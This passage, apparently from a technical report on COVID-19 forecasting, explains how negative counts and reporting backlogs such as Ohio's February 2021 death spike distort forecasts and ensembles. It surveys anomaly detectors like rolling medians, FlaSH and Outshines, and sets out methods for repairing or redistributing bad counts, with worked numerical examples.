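For longer horizons, the baseline adds up several random changes. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) simulates 10,000 such paths, each the sum of four draws from a pool of this kind. With four extreme values out of 24, the chance that a path includes at least one jump of 700 is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. Forecasts of other diseases also use this baseline, including the West Nile virus forecasts in *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*.

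A bad baseline score also lowers every other model's relative WIS. This probably happened to some extent during the pandemic. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* found that the baseline's large errors tended to come in weeks with large outliers, such as those caused by a state reporting many old deaths at once. Most other models had no unusual errors in those weeks, perhaps because their teams had adjusted the recent data.

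### Negative counts

Some methods accept a negative count and produce meaningless forecasts. In the invented week from the first section, the agency reported 120 cases on Wednesday and −40 on Thursday. The last-value baseline would predict −40 for Friday. The growth factor is −40/120 = −⅓, so the growth rule would predict 13 cases on Friday, −4 on Saturday and 1 on Sunday. A false zero is just as bad for the growth rule, which would predict zero for every later day and then have to divide by zero at the next update. The Hub rejected submissions with negative predictions, but this check did not change the input data.

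Other methods can't use a negative count. Many forecasters model the logarithm of the counts, because epidemics grow by multiplication and a forecast converted back from logarithms can't be negative. Zero has no logarithm, so they usually use log(1 + x), as *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) does when it fits its statistical forecasters to weekly hospital admissions. Adding 1 doesn't make a count of −40 usable, because −39 has no logarithm either.

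Models made specifically for counts have a similar problem. The Poisson distribution with mean λ gives a count x the probability

P(x) = e^(−λ) λ^x / x!, for x = 0, 1, 2, …

and gives every negative number a probability of zero. To fit the model, software looks for the parameters that make the whole series most likely. If the days are independent given those parameters, the likelihood of the series is the product of the daily probabilities, so a single −40 makes it zero whatever the parameters are. No set of parameters is then better than any other. The negative binomial distribution allows more variation than the Poisson, but it also starts at zero and fails in the same way.

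After such a failure, the forecaster at least knows that something is wrong. A spike has a defined logarithm and a positive, if tiny, probability, so the software will fit a model to it without raising an error. It will also rescale the series as usual, although the spike distorts the mean and standard deviation used to calculate every z-score.

### Ohio, February 2021

Ohio had reported 11,856 COVID-19 deaths as of 10 February 2021. The state's health department then announced that it might have missed as many as 4,000 more. According to CBS News' *COVID-19 In Ohio* (2021), the department blamed problems with reconciling and reporting deaths, mostly in November and December, which it had discovered during a routine staff training.

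The department added the missing deaths over several days. On Thursday it reported 721 deaths, 650 of them from the backlog (News 5 Cleveland, *Ohio reports 2,086 new cases, 721 deaths after under-reporting*). Those 650 made up about 17% of all COVID-19 deaths announced in the United States that day, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Ohio begins adding 4k deaths to COVID-19 totals following data collection error* (2021). By Saturday, the state's total had risen by 4,484, or 38%, in three days to 16,340 (News 5 Cleveland, *Feb. 13*).

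Teams submitted their forecasts on Mondays, two days after the Hub's week ended, so on 15 February the latest observation contained the whole spike. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths*, report that about one third of that week's forecasts for Ohio predicted far more deaths than the state had ever reported. The forecasts plotted in the paper differed by five orders of magnitude.

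A rough calculation helps explain that range. Without the backlog, Thursday's count was 71 deaths, or about 500 a week at that rate. An increase from 500 deaths one week to 4,500 the next is growth by a factor of 9. A forecast that repeated this growth for four more weeks would reach 4,500 × 9⁴, or about 29.5 million deaths in the fourth week, in a state of fewer than 12 million people. The teams' models were more elaborate, but any model that extends a recent growth rate without a limit can fail in the same way.

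By 22 February, the deaths had been moved to earlier dates in the data the Hub used. A Cleveland Fed (2021) summary also reflects the change. It gives Ohio an average of 21 deaths a day for the two weeks to 21 February, an average that would have been above 300 with the spike still in place. Teams whose models had followed the spike now had forecasts of a surge that was no longer in the data.

A third of the forecasts failed in Ohio, whereas most models in the wider evaluation of death forecasts coped with such weeks. But that evaluation covered only 28 models that had submitted forecasts regularly, and it described how they generally performed. Even among those, all but one had a higher mean WIS than median WIS, which suggests occasional very bad forecasts.

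### Combining forecasts by mean or median

The Hub's official forecast was an *ensemble*, a combination of the forecasts from many teams. Suppose five models predict next week's cases, and the fourth-week error from the growth rule above turns up as one of the predictions:

640, 690, 700, 720 and 22,400.

The mean is 25,150 / 5 = 5,030, seven times as high as any of the four sensible forecasts. The median is 700. If the wild forecast were 22 million, the mean would rise to about 4.4 million and the median would still be 700.

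Giving the outlying model less weight only partly solves the problem. A *trained* ensemble weights models by their past performance, so it might give this one a weight of 2% and divide the rest equally among the others. The weighted mean is then 0.02 × 22,400 + 0.98 × 687.5 ≈ 1,122, more than 50% above every sensible forecast. In Ohio, the median ensemble remained reasonable, unlike a trained ensemble based on a weighted mean. Weighting by past performance also offers limited protection because a model that has been reliable for months can still fail on its first big backlog.

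The Hub took the median separately at each quantile level, which also protected the ends of the intervals. Bad forecasts can still shift a median, however. If a third of the forecasts are far too high, the median of the whole group is about the 75th percentile of the sound ones, which is a modest shift when the sound forecasts agree. If the spike makes more than half the models forecast far too high, the median will be far too high as well.

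The Hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, seven months before the Ohio spike. Until then, its staff had manually removed forecasts that looked like outliers. *Comparing ensemble approaches for short-term probabilistic COVID-19 forecasts in the U.S.* (Brooks, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on weekly deaths in 56 states and territories. The median did about as well as the baseline or better on every forecast date and at every horizon from one to four weeks. The mean did worse than the baseline on four-week forecasts made on two dates in August.

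Ray and colleagues later found that mean and median ensembles scored about the same most of the time, but that the mean occasionally failed badly, as it did in Ohio. They excluded weeks with negative reported totals from scoring. In Europe, where they tested forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022, the mean ensemble's average WIS for deaths was about 666 worse than the median's. According to *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, the European hub also switched from the mean to the median.

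The Hub adopted a weighted median for deaths in November 2021. But if one model has more than half the weight, the weighted median equals that model's forecast and no longer protects against an anomalous value in it. For US cases between May 2021 and March 2022, the weighted median had an average WIS about 2,387 worse than the unweighted one. Ray and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the Delta and Omicron waves, when it gave high weight to models that had predicted the rise and then overshot the peak. From January 2022, the Hub capped each model's weight at 30%.

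The median discards extreme forecasts even when they are right. Ray and colleagues found that no more than two forecasters accurately predicted the exponential growth at the start of new waves of cases. A median of several dozen forecasts discards those two just as it discards a forecast inflated by a reporting backlog, and the Hub's median forecasts of cases did tend to be too low.

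## Detecting anomalies and telling them from real outbreaks

Detection methods find unusual values, but most unusual values could be either errors or real changes in the epidemic. Negative counts are the exception, because they are always wrong. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing and Integrating US COVID-19 Data from Multiple Sources with Anomaly Detection*, state the rule in terms of totals. For any day s before day t,

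C(s) ≤ C(t).

Requiring that cumulative totals never fall is the same as requiring every daily count to be zero or more. The rule needs no threshold, but it doesn't identify the day with the mistake. Totals of 100, 110, 170 and 130 break it on the fourth day, although the third total is probably the wrong one. The rule also misses backlogs, and corrections too small to push the daily count below zero, like the one that left Hubei with a count of 349 cases.

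To find spikes, Wang and colleagues limit how fast a total may rise. The average daily increase over an interval must stay below one threshold, and the first day's increase divided by that average must stay below another. If a total rises by 700 in a week and 400 of those cases come on the first day, the average is 100 a day and the ratio is 4. Users choose both thresholds. One spike in the paper appeared when New Jersey added 1,854 probable deaths that may have occurred much earlier. Another, in a Texas county, may have come from cases in state prisons. Those would be real infections, so a count can exceed a threshold without being an error.

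### A rolling median with limits

Suppose a region reports these counts on ten successive days:

90, 100, 96, 112, 104, −40, 114, 100, 420, 108.

The two middle values in sorted order are 100 and 104, so the median is 102. Subtracting it from each count gives the residuals

−12, −2, −6, 10, 2, −142, 12, −2, 318, 6.

Their 25th percentile is −5 and their 75th percentile is 9, so the IQR is 14. With a multiplier of 2, the limits are

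102 ± 2 × 14, or 74 and 130,

and the method flags −40 and 420. A rule based on the mean and standard deviation would have missed both. The mean is 120 and the standard deviation is 115, mostly because of the two bad values, so limits at three standard deviations would be about −224 and 464.

The rolling-median detector in epiprocess, an R package from CMU Delphi, works this way. In a longer series, the window moves with each date, covering the ten days before it and the ten days after it. Delphi's *R/outliers.R* contains the default settings, and its *Detect and correct outliers in signals* applies the package to real data with wider limits and stricter treatment of negative counts than the defaults.

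| Setting | Default | Worked example for Florida and New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Window for the median or trend | 21 days, centred | 21 days, centred |
| Window for the IQR | 21 days, centred | 21 days, centred |
| Multiplier | 2 | 2.5 |
| Flag all negative counts | No | Yes |
| Take logarithms first | No | No |

The example flags 22 of 730 daily counts. One of them, New Jersey's −8 on 19 July 2020, is certainly wrong. Another is Florida's 15,300 on 12 July 2020, which the package would replace with 10,181. Florida's cases had been rising sharply since early June, so the excess could have been a backlog, new infections or both.

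The data for this example date from May 2022, so the windows for July 2020 were complete. A forecaster working in July 2020 would have had no counts after the current day. Suppose counts have grown by exactly 10% a day for three weeks and reach 1,000 today. Today's window contains only 11 values, and their median is the count from five days ago, 621. With the default multiplier, the upper limit is 985, so the method flags today's count even though it is genuine. A multiplier of 2.5 raises the limit to 1,076, and the count passes. If growth continues for ten more days, the median of the completed window is 1,000 and neither multiplier flags today's count.

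### Allowing for weekdays

A rolling median treats a high Sunday and a high Monday alike, even where Mondays are always high. STL avoids this by splitting each count into three parts:

x(t) = trend + weekly pattern + remainder.

If the trend is 100, and Mondays usually run 40 above it and Sundays 50 below it, a count of 145 has a remainder of 5 on a Monday and 95 on a Sunday. The epiprocess version then calculates limits as before, with trend plus weekly pattern in place of the median. It uses 21-day settings for the trend, the weekly pattern and the IQR, and a fitting method that gives extreme values less weight. It can't handle missing days, so the user has to fill them in first.

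Estimating a weekly pattern is useful only where one exists. Wang and colleagues tested more than 3,000 US counties from March to July 2020 and found a significant seven-day cycle in case counts in only 701. At state level, the cycle was significant by every test they used in 22 states. In a small county, STL may therefore fit a weekly pattern to noise.

### Forecast errors as a test

Another way to judge a count is to forecast it from other data and flag it if

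|x(t) − f(t)| > δ,

where f(t) is the forecast and δ is the largest acceptable error. Wang and colleagues use this test only on counts that have already broken a speed limit. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. Compare several data sources and choose the one with the fewest anomalies.
2. Find falls in the cumulative total and repair them.
3. Find spikes and look for an explanation in news reports and social media.
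4. If a spike seems to need correction, estimate what the count should have been. The options include a time-series model for counts and a model of how the epidemic spreads between counties.
5. If the count differs from the estimate by more than δ, investigate which earlier days the extra cases belong to, and spread the excess over them in proportion to their counts.

For example, if a region reports 1,000 cases and the model gives 200, the excess is 800. Spreading that excess over affected days with 100, 100 and 200 cases, in proportion to their counts, would add 200, 200 and 400 cases.

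This method relies heavily on people checking the news, because the size of a forecast error doesn't show whether the forecast or the count is wrong. The choice of δ also matters, since an error of 50 cases is large in a county that normally has ten and trivial in California.

Wang and colleagues also look for dates on which the slope of a series changes, by fitting two straight lines that meet at an unknown point. In daily cases from summer 2020, they found such dates in California, Florida, Missouri and Nevada, all in June. Most of the changes were sudden increases, as one would expect at the start of a wave, so their software only issues a warning and leaves the decision to the user.

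### Requiring several detectors to agree

Different detectors make different mistakes, so some forecasters combine them. The epiprocess example runs a rolling median, STL with a weekly pattern and STL without one, then takes the median of the three upper limits and the median of the three lower limits. This flags a count when at least two of the three detectors would flag it.

*COFFEE* (Castro, Fairchild and colleagues, 2021), a forecasting model from Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses a stricter rule. It runs five outlier detectors, accounting for possible weekday effects, and treats a count as an outlier if at least three flag it. It then adjusts the count rather than deleting it, and fits the rest of the model to the adjusted data.

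To see why voting can help, suppose each detector flags 5% of good counts and 80% of bad ones. If their mistakes were independent, at least three of five would flag a good count with probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

and a bad count with probability 94%. But the detectors all use the same series, so their mistakes aren't independent. On the first steep day of a new wave, most of them are likely to be wrong together.

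### Screening thousands of series

Delphi receives far more series than anyone can check by eye, so its researchers have built tools to find the values that most need human review. *Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams* (Joshi, Mazaitis and colleagues, 2023) introduced FlaSH, which ranks the latest values of many series by how far they depart from a forecast.

FlaSH first divides the history into periods, such as waves and quiet stretches, using change points that fit all the counties in a state. Within each period, it replaces impossible values and values more than three standard deviations from the mean for their weekday. It then removes the weekly pattern and replaces any other values more than three standard deviations from the overall mean. Finally, it uses an autoregressive model to forecast each day's value from the previous seven days.

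FlaSH then converts the forecast error into a probability. If a county of 100,000 people has a forecast of 100 cases, FlaSH assumes that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a reported case that day. The chance of more than 130 cases is then about 0.2%. Because the model itself may be wrong that often, FlaSH compares this figure with past figures from all the counties in the state. If p is the resulting probability, the score is |2p − 1|, which is close to 1 when the count is far too high or far too low.

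The weekday check cannot flag anomalies in short periods. A period can be as short as four weeks, and so contain only four Mondays. No value among four can be as much as two standard deviations from their mean, so none can reach the threshold of three. The check starts to work only in periods of about ten weeks or more.

In a preregistered test, FlaSH and eight other methods each picked out their most unusual values over 100 days in five case series, which covered the United States, Pennsylvania, Arkansas, Queens County in New York and Coamo in Puerto Rico. Thirteen Delphi members who work with public health data marked which of these values deserved investigation and ranked them. FlaSH agreed with the majority 80% of the time, but a method that dismissed every value would have agreed about 72% of the time, because the majority wanted to investigate only 25 of the 89 candidates.

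FlaSH did better on values that most experts considered worth investigating, but that at least 40% of those experts thought they would probably have missed without help. It gave these values an average rank of 1.33. The next best method, a neural network called DeepLog, gave them 2.33, but it couldn't finish training on all 3,341 case series within a day on an ordinary computer.

Delphi began using FlaSH on selected series in February 2023. By then, the data it received had grown to 3–4 million values a day across 200,000–300,000 series, and at that scale existing methods gave thousands of values the same top score. For example, a method that ranks each new value against 100 past values in its series gives the same score to everything above the previous maximum. *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Outshines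 to break these ties.

Outshines takes the scores from any detector and compares them with recent extreme scores from the whole country. It groups regions in the same larger area, such as the counties in a state, and records each group's highest score each day. With 369 groups and 28 days, this gives 10,332 reference scores for each type of data. A value ranks near the top only if its score is extreme compared with these reference scores.

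The detector that Delphi used with Outshines compares each value with a weighted average of nearby days. It multiplies the standardised difference by the logarithm of the population, so the same standardised difference counts 1.7 times as much for the whole United States as for a county of 100,000. It is better suited to detecting one-day jumps than the start of a wave. Joshi and colleagues noticed that its scores differed from the experts' on turning points and on trends longer than a week.

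Seventeen experts ranked a small set of outliers from a snapshot of 6,383 series taken on 27 July 2023. Joshi and colleagues used the AUC to measure agreement with the experts, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Outshines scored 0.95 with this detector and 0.78 with FlaSH, and every other combination did worse. But the test favoured Outshines, because the researchers had chosen outliers that covered a wide range of Outshines scores, including many that an older method could not tell apart.

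The best-known result comes from daily use of Outshines in July and August 2023. Experts using it found outliers worth investigating 9.1 times faster than volunteers who had looked through the data without any detection method, although the paper's own rates (0.43 a minute with Outshines and 0.033 without) imply 13 times. Comparing Outshines with the older ranking method is fairer. The older method left about 14,000 values tied for first place each day, while Outshines left about 21. For a week, experts reviewed ten of the older method's tied values, chosen at random, and then the top ten from Outshines. They worked about four times faster with Outshines.

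Delphi later built a full review system around the ranking. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month test of that system. Reviewers recorded events 54 times faster than with their previous tool, which required them to search the data by hand. The events were a mix of reporting problems and real changes in disease. None of these three evaluations measured whether finding the events improved a forecast.

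### When a backlog looks like a new wave

Suppose a region has been reporting 100 cases a day and reports 200 today. The table shows three ways the series might continue.

| Day | Backlog release | Wider case definition | New wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Today | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Tomorrow | 100 | 200 | 220 |
| In two days | 100 | 200 | 242 |
| In three days | 100 | 200 | 266 |

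A reporting spike and the start of a real outbreak can look identical in the data up to today, so no calculation on that data can separate them with certainty. The size of the jump is still a clue. An epidemic that doubles every three days, which is very fast, grows by only 26% a day, so a doubling overnight is probably due at least partly to reporting. Doubling doesn't help distinguish them in weekly totals, because a real wave can easily double from one week to the next.

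A few more days usually settle the question. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*, look for sustained growth instead of single unusual values. Their method, LRTrend, fits a line to the logarithms of recent counts:

log y(t) = α + βt + noise.

The slope β is the daily growth rate. In a seven-day window with six counts of 100 and a final count of 200, the fitted growth is 7.7% a day, which looks like a serious outbreak. In a 21-day window with the same final count it is only 0.9%. Longer windows also reduce the effect of ordinary noise, because the variance of the estimated slope is

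12σ² / (n³ − n)

for n days with noise of standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.057 for seven days and 0.011 for 21. Growth of 5% a day would be invisible in the shorter window and obvious in the longer one, but only after it had lasted for most of the three weeks.

Lyu and colleagues tested LRTrend on 12 kinds of daily data from US hospital referral regions between January 2021 and June 2022. They identified true periods of case growth by smoothing hospital admissions, case counts and insurance claims in hindsight, which gave 488 periods in 152 regions. With a 21-day window and a 5% false positive rate, LRTrend detected 80–95% of these periods in real time from each of the three sources, with an average delay of less than two weeks. The detection rates are high partly because the same sources were used to define the growth periods, but the results were similar when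 admissions alone were used.

Detection delayed by up to two weeks is useful to a hospital preparing for a wave, but less useful to a forecaster who has to decide today whether to keep the latest count.

### Evidence from outside the series

The most direct evidence is a note from the agency. If it gives the test dates of the new cases, a forecaster can see whether they belong to the past few days or to several earlier weeks. Without a note, comparing data sources helps. When Wyoming began to include probable cases in April 2020, Wang and colleagues found that the resulting jump appeared on a different date in each of four data sources. A single rise in infections can't have four different dates, so this pattern points to a reporting change.

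Test numbers can also help. If a region normally reports 2,000 tests and 100 positives, then 4,000 tests and 200 positives suggest a double batch, while 2,000 tests and 200 positives suggest more infection. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a backlog may contain only positive results, and people get tested more when a wave begins. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the share of positives in one company's antigen tests, used by itself, typically caught less than 20% of the periods of growth.

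Hospital admissions usually reach the public through a different reporting chain, so a backlog of cases shouldn't affect them. But admissions rise later than infections, so flat admissions on the day cases jump don't rule out a wave. Wastewater is another source that doesn't depend on who gets tested. In *Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System*, Link, Garrido and colleagues (2026) assess whether it identifies the starts and peaks of outbreaks in 281 US counties. They consider this more useful for decisions than its correlation with case counts. In *A prospective real time early warning system to anticipate onsets and peaks*, Garrido Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2025) combine Google searches with official data on respiratory diseases, because the official data run one to two weeks behind.

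Combining weak signals can produce a fairly strong one. LRTrend calculates a p-value for each source, converts it to a z-score and adds the z-scores. Two independent sources with p-values of 0.06 give a combined p-value of 0.014 when weighted equally. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, combining the five medium-quality sources detected 21% more periods of growth on average than the best of them alone, and combining the four weakest detected 50% more. But if several sources can fail together, for example because one laboratory supplies both case and test data, they aren't independent and the combined result will look too certain.

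Case counts from neighbouring areas can be hard to interpret because the areas often share a reporting system as well as an epidemic. Jersakova, Lomax and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Imputation of COVID-19 Positive Test Counts for Nowcasting Under Reporting Lag*, studied how quickly English local authorities received their test results. In October 2020, the share of Manchester's results that had arrived after two days varied from day to day, and the shares in nearby authorities varied in much the same way. A jump across a whole region could therefore be a shared backlog. A jump that stops exactly at a state border is even more suspicious, since infections spread across state borders and most reporting systems cover a single state.

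Lyu and colleagues improved detection of real waves, often by 10–20%, by averaging growth rates over regions whose past epidemics had been similar. Averaging over the geographically nearest regions tended to make detection worse.

Revisions to earlier dates can also help identify reporting errors. After the technical problem that held back British cases in autumn 2020, the authorities added 15,841 positive tests to the correct dates. Jersakova and colleagues propose detecting such failures by comparing two estimates of each day's final count, one made before any results for that day arrive and one made after several days of reports. If the two repeatedly disagree, the reporting process has probably changed. The same model estimates the probability that infections have passed a chosen level, so it can produce separate warnings for reporting errors and real increases.

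A person still needs to investigate some anomalies. A sharp rise in hospitalisations may reflect a new rule about how hospitals record them, and Joshi and colleagues point out that an automatic method could take several days to adapt. *Unsupervised Consensus-Based Anomaly Detection for Spatiotemporal Malaria Incidence in Ghana* (2026) recommends several ways to follow up unusual malaria records, including checking the data, checking the supply of tests and sending a team into the field.

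### What each mistake costs

A forecaster can mistakenly keep an anomaly or remove a real increase. Nevada's case counts had large reporting spikes in March and July 2022, while cases were falling. Joshi and colleagues show that similar spikes then appeared in the forecasts teams sent to CDC.

To compare the two mistakes, suppose weekly cases jump from 700 to 1,400. The next week will have 700 cases if a backlog caused the jump, or 2,800 if the cause is a wave that doubles every week. The table gives the absolute error of the last-value baseline.

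| Decision | Error if it was a backlog | Error if it was a wave |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 1,400 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Replace it with 700 | 0 | 2,100 |

Replacing the count reduces the forecast error by 700 cases if it was a backlog and increases it by 700 if it was a wave, so replacement lowers the expected error whenever a backlog is more likely than not. A hospital might want much stronger evidence before dismissing the increase, because being unprepared for a wave is usually worse than preparing for one that never comes.

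Frequent false alarms can also lead reviewers to miss real events. Delphi once tried automatic alerts based on z-scores in a moving window and got tens of thousands a day. According to Joshi and colleagues, reviewers stopped using the alerts and went back to browsing the data by intuition, guided partly by the news, and then missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

Missed anomalies can impair detection long after they occur because they remain in the historical data used to set the baseline. *Statistical Methods for Improving Real-Time Outbreak Detection* (Gopaluni, 2025) argues that outbreak detection has to account for irregularities in past data as well as delays in the newest reports. For example, an old spike left in the data makes a z-score rule less likely to flag the next real outbreak.

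## Repairing negative counts and redistributing spikes

Suppose a new surveillance system records 100 cases a day for six days and −200 on the seventh. The cumulative count rises to 600 and then falls to 400. Because the system is new, the deleted cases must all have come from that week, so 400 is the right total for the seven days. But nobody outside the agency knows which days the deleted cases came from, or how many new cases there were on the seventh day.

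The table shows how common repairs change this week.

| Repair | Days 1 to 6 | Day 7 | Total | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 a day | −200 | 400 | Impossible fall |
| Set day 7 to zero | 100 a day | 0 | 600 | Falls to zero on day 7 |
| Delete day 7 | 100 a day | Blank | 600 | Flat at 100 |
| Copy the cumulative count from day 6 | 100 a day | 0 | 600 | Falls to zero on day 7 |
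| Limit day 7 to 80% of the recent minimum | 100 a day | 80 | 680 | Falls slightly |
| Carry the deficit backwards | 100 on days 1 to 4, then 0 | 0 | 400 | Falls to zero on day 5 |
| Put 100 on day 7, then scale all seven days | 57.1 a day | 57.1 | 400 | Flat at 57 |

Only the last two repairs produce daily counts that still add up to the latest cumulative count. However, the last-value baseline would predict zero daily cases with the first of these repairs and 57 with the second.

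### Repairs that leave the total too high

The simplest repair is to replace any negative count with zero, which prevents the failures that negative numbers cause in logarithms and count models. CMU Delphi's *Examples of Preprocessing and Models* does this to cases and deaths before fitting a forecasting model. But the 200 cases that the agency deleted stay in the series, and if the negative count is the latest one, the model starts from a day with no cases.

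Deleting the negative value, as Our World in Data does, gives a better starting point, because a last-value forecast then uses the 100 cases from day 6. But it also leaves in the series the cases that the correction was meant to remove, and the forecaster has to either use a method that accepts gaps or fill the gap.

When a cumulative total fell, Madlock-Brown and colleagues replaced it with the previous day's total. On day 7 this has the same effect as setting the daily count to zero, but the two repairs give different results afterwards. If the region reports 100 new cases on each of the next three days, its published totals are 500, 600 and 700. Copying keeps the total at 600 until the published figure catches up, so days 7, 8 and 9 all have zero cases and the total is correct again from day 9. In effect, the rule subtracts the deleted cases from later days. Madlock-Brown and colleagues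 used it only when the problem lasted one to three days, and left the counts negative when it lasted longer.

*Modeling and tracking Covid-19 cases using Big Data analytics on HPCC system* (Villanustre, Chala and colleagues, 2021) sets an upper and a lower limit on each day's count. The upper limit is 1.25 times the highest count of the previous eight days, and the lower limit is the lowest of those counts divided by 1.25. If the lowest count was 100, a count of −200 becomes 100/1.25 = 80. This is a plausible value for one day, but it makes the total even less accurate than setting the count to zero would. The paper sensibly uses the limited series to calculate growth rates and the original series for cumulative figures.

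### Carrying the deficit backwards

A fall in the total means that some earlier totals were too high. Majeed and colleagues correct them by starting from the latest total and working back one day at a time, lowering any total that is higher than the one after it. With C*(t) for the corrected total on day t,

C*(t) = min[C(t), C*(t+1)].

In the example, the total on day 7 is 400, so the totals of 600 on day 6 and 500 on day 5 also become 400. The total on day 4 is already 400, so it doesn't change. The daily counts are then 100 on each of the first four days and zero on the last three. For Santa Barbara County, the same rule lowers the total for 26 June 2020 from 2,742 to 2,712.

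Other researchers do the equivalent with daily counts. *Dataset of COVID-19 outbreak and potential predictive features in the USA* sets the negative day to zero and subtracts the deficit from the day before, repeating the step if that day becomes negative too. The example needs two steps, but one was always enough in the dataset's county data. *The COVID-19 Pandemic, Community Mobility and the Effectiveness of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions* (Fellows, Slayton and Hakim, 2020) also subtracts deficits from the most recent earlier counts.

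Carrying a negative count back conserves the total, but it subtracts cases from the most recent days, which influence a forecast most. The rule is reasonable when someone mistyped yesterday's total and corrected it today. It works badly for a large correction that covers a long period, such as the French one of May 2021, which left a daily count of −348,846. At 15,000 cases a day, carrying that back would replace more than three weeks of French counts with zeros.

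Majeed and colleagues also average each run of zeros with the first non-zero count after it. If the region in the example reports 100 cases on day 8, days 5 to 8 become 25 each. This removes the zeros, but cases now appear to fall by three quarters and then recover.

### Estimating the day and scaling the history

In *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide*, Krymova, Béjar and colleagues (2021) repair a negative count in two steps. They first estimate what that day's count should have been, then subtract the deleted cases from the whole earlier history.

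The estimate starts from the count a week earlier and multiplies it by the latest weekly growth. Write X(t) for the sum of the seven daily counts up to and including day t. The replacement is

x̂(t) = x(t−7) × X(t−1) / X(t−8).

(The printed formula uses xₜ for the count a week earlier, but the accompanying text makes the meaning clear.) If last Sunday had 50 cases and the weekly total has since risen from 700 to 840, the estimate for this Sunday is 50 × 840/700 = 60. Using the same weekday avoids replacing a Sunday count with one typical of a Saturday. The rule needs two weeks of earlier counts, and an error in any of them can affect the estimate. For example, a backlog of 700 cases in the latest week would raise it from 60 to 110.

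In the second step, Krymova and colleagues multiply all earlier counts by a constant c so that the series matches the lower cumulative count. Their printed formula for c divides the total including the negative count by the total before it, which gives 400/600 in the example. This reduces each of the first six days to 66.7 cases, for a sum of 400. Adding the estimate of 100 for day 7 brings the total to 500, which is 100 more than the cumulative count it should match.

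There are two easy ways to conserve the total. Scaling all seven days by 400/700, as in the table, gives 57.1 cases a day. Keeping 100 on day 7 and scaling only the first six days, by 300/600, gives 50 cases a day followed by 100, so cases seem to double overnight.

The choice makes little difference when the history is longer. If a count of −200 follows 200 days of 100 cases, the total is 19,800. The printed factor is then 0.990, and either way of conserving the total gives a factor of about 0.985, so the latest day differs from earlier days by at most 1.5%.

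Scaling spreads a correction over the entire history, which is wrong if the mistakes all come from one period. In the French correction, the new total was 0.941 times the old one, so scaling would lower every count since the start of the pandemic by about 6%. The authorities' own recalculation lowered incidence by 12% and covered only three months. The scaled counts for those months would still be about 7% too high, while counts from 2020 would be too low. Scaling is still much better than three weeks of zeros, and it leaves the recent trend almost unchanged.

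### Repairing a spike

A backlog release inflates one day's count with cases that are usually real but belong to earlier days. Suppose a region's true counts rise by 10 a day, from 100 on Monday to 160 on Sunday. From Wednesday to Saturday, one laboratory fails to report 60 cases a day, and on Sunday it reports all 240.

| Repair | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
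| None | 100 | 110 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 400 | 910 |
| Cap at 1.25 times the recent maximum | 100 | 110 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 138 | 648 |
| Interpolate between Saturday and next Monday | 100 | 110 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 130 | 640 |
| Spread 240 cases equally over six days | 140 | 150 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 160 | 910 |
| Spread 240 cases in proportion to counts | 147 | 162 | 88 | 103 | 118 | 132 | 160 | 910 |
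| Move the cases to their true dates | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 910 |

Capping and interpolation don't require knowing when the cases occurred, but they remove more than 260 cases from the series and leave the Wednesday to Saturday counts too low. Interpolation replaces the spike with a value between its neighbours, here Saturday's 90 and the following Monday's 170, so the low Saturday count pulls the estimate down.

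Villanustre and colleagues' cap worked well on a spike in New Jersey, which reported nearly 1,800 deaths on 25 June 2020 against an average of about 50. It is less suited to a backlog reported over several days, because its limit is based on the recent maximum of the uncapped counts. If a region that normally has 100 cases reports 1,000 on two successive days, the cap reduces the first day to 125. The limit for the second day is then 1,250, so that day's count stays at 1,000.

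Replacement values from outlier detectors also change the total. In the example from CMU Delphi, replacing Florida's count for 12 July 2020 removes 5,119 cases from the corrected column. Several of New Jersey's counts also change, including those for 13 August (from 694 to 404), 14 August (from 619 to 397) and 16 August (from 40 to 366). Some of the cases in the two high counts may have belonged to the low one, but the package replaces each value separately, and the three days lose 186 cases between them.

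### Choosing which days receive the cases

Both methods in the table for spreading the backlog conserve the total, but they require knowing how many of Sunday's 400 cases were old and which period to spread them over, and the series contains neither. If the agency doesn't report how many were old, the forecaster can use a model to estimate how many cases belong to that day and treat the rest as old, as in the procedure from Wang and colleagues in the previous section.

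In this example, spreading cases in proportion to earlier counts is less accurate than spreading them equally. Its errors from Monday to Saturday add up to 198 cases, compared with 160 for equal spreading, because the days with missing cases have the lowest counts and so receive the fewest cases back. Proportional spreading would be right if the laboratory handled a fixed share of the region's tests and had failed all week, because each day would then be missing the same fraction of its cases.

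Knowing the dates of the failure reduces error more than choosing the better formula. Spreading the 240 cases equally over Wednesday to Saturday recovers the true counts exactly, and spreading them in proportion over the same four days leaves errors that total only 32.

Equal spreading is also the usual repair for weekends without reports. Krymova and colleagues divide the count on the first reporting day equally between that day and the missing days before it, so 0, 0 and 300 become 100 a day. Majeed and colleagues average each zero with the next count, which has the same effect. Both rules assume that the zeros come before the combined count. In the earlier table of three collectors, Collector C's zeros came after it. Its counts of 64, 0, 44 and 0 from Saturday to Tuesday should become 32, 32, 22 and 22, but averaging gives 32, 22, 22 and 16.

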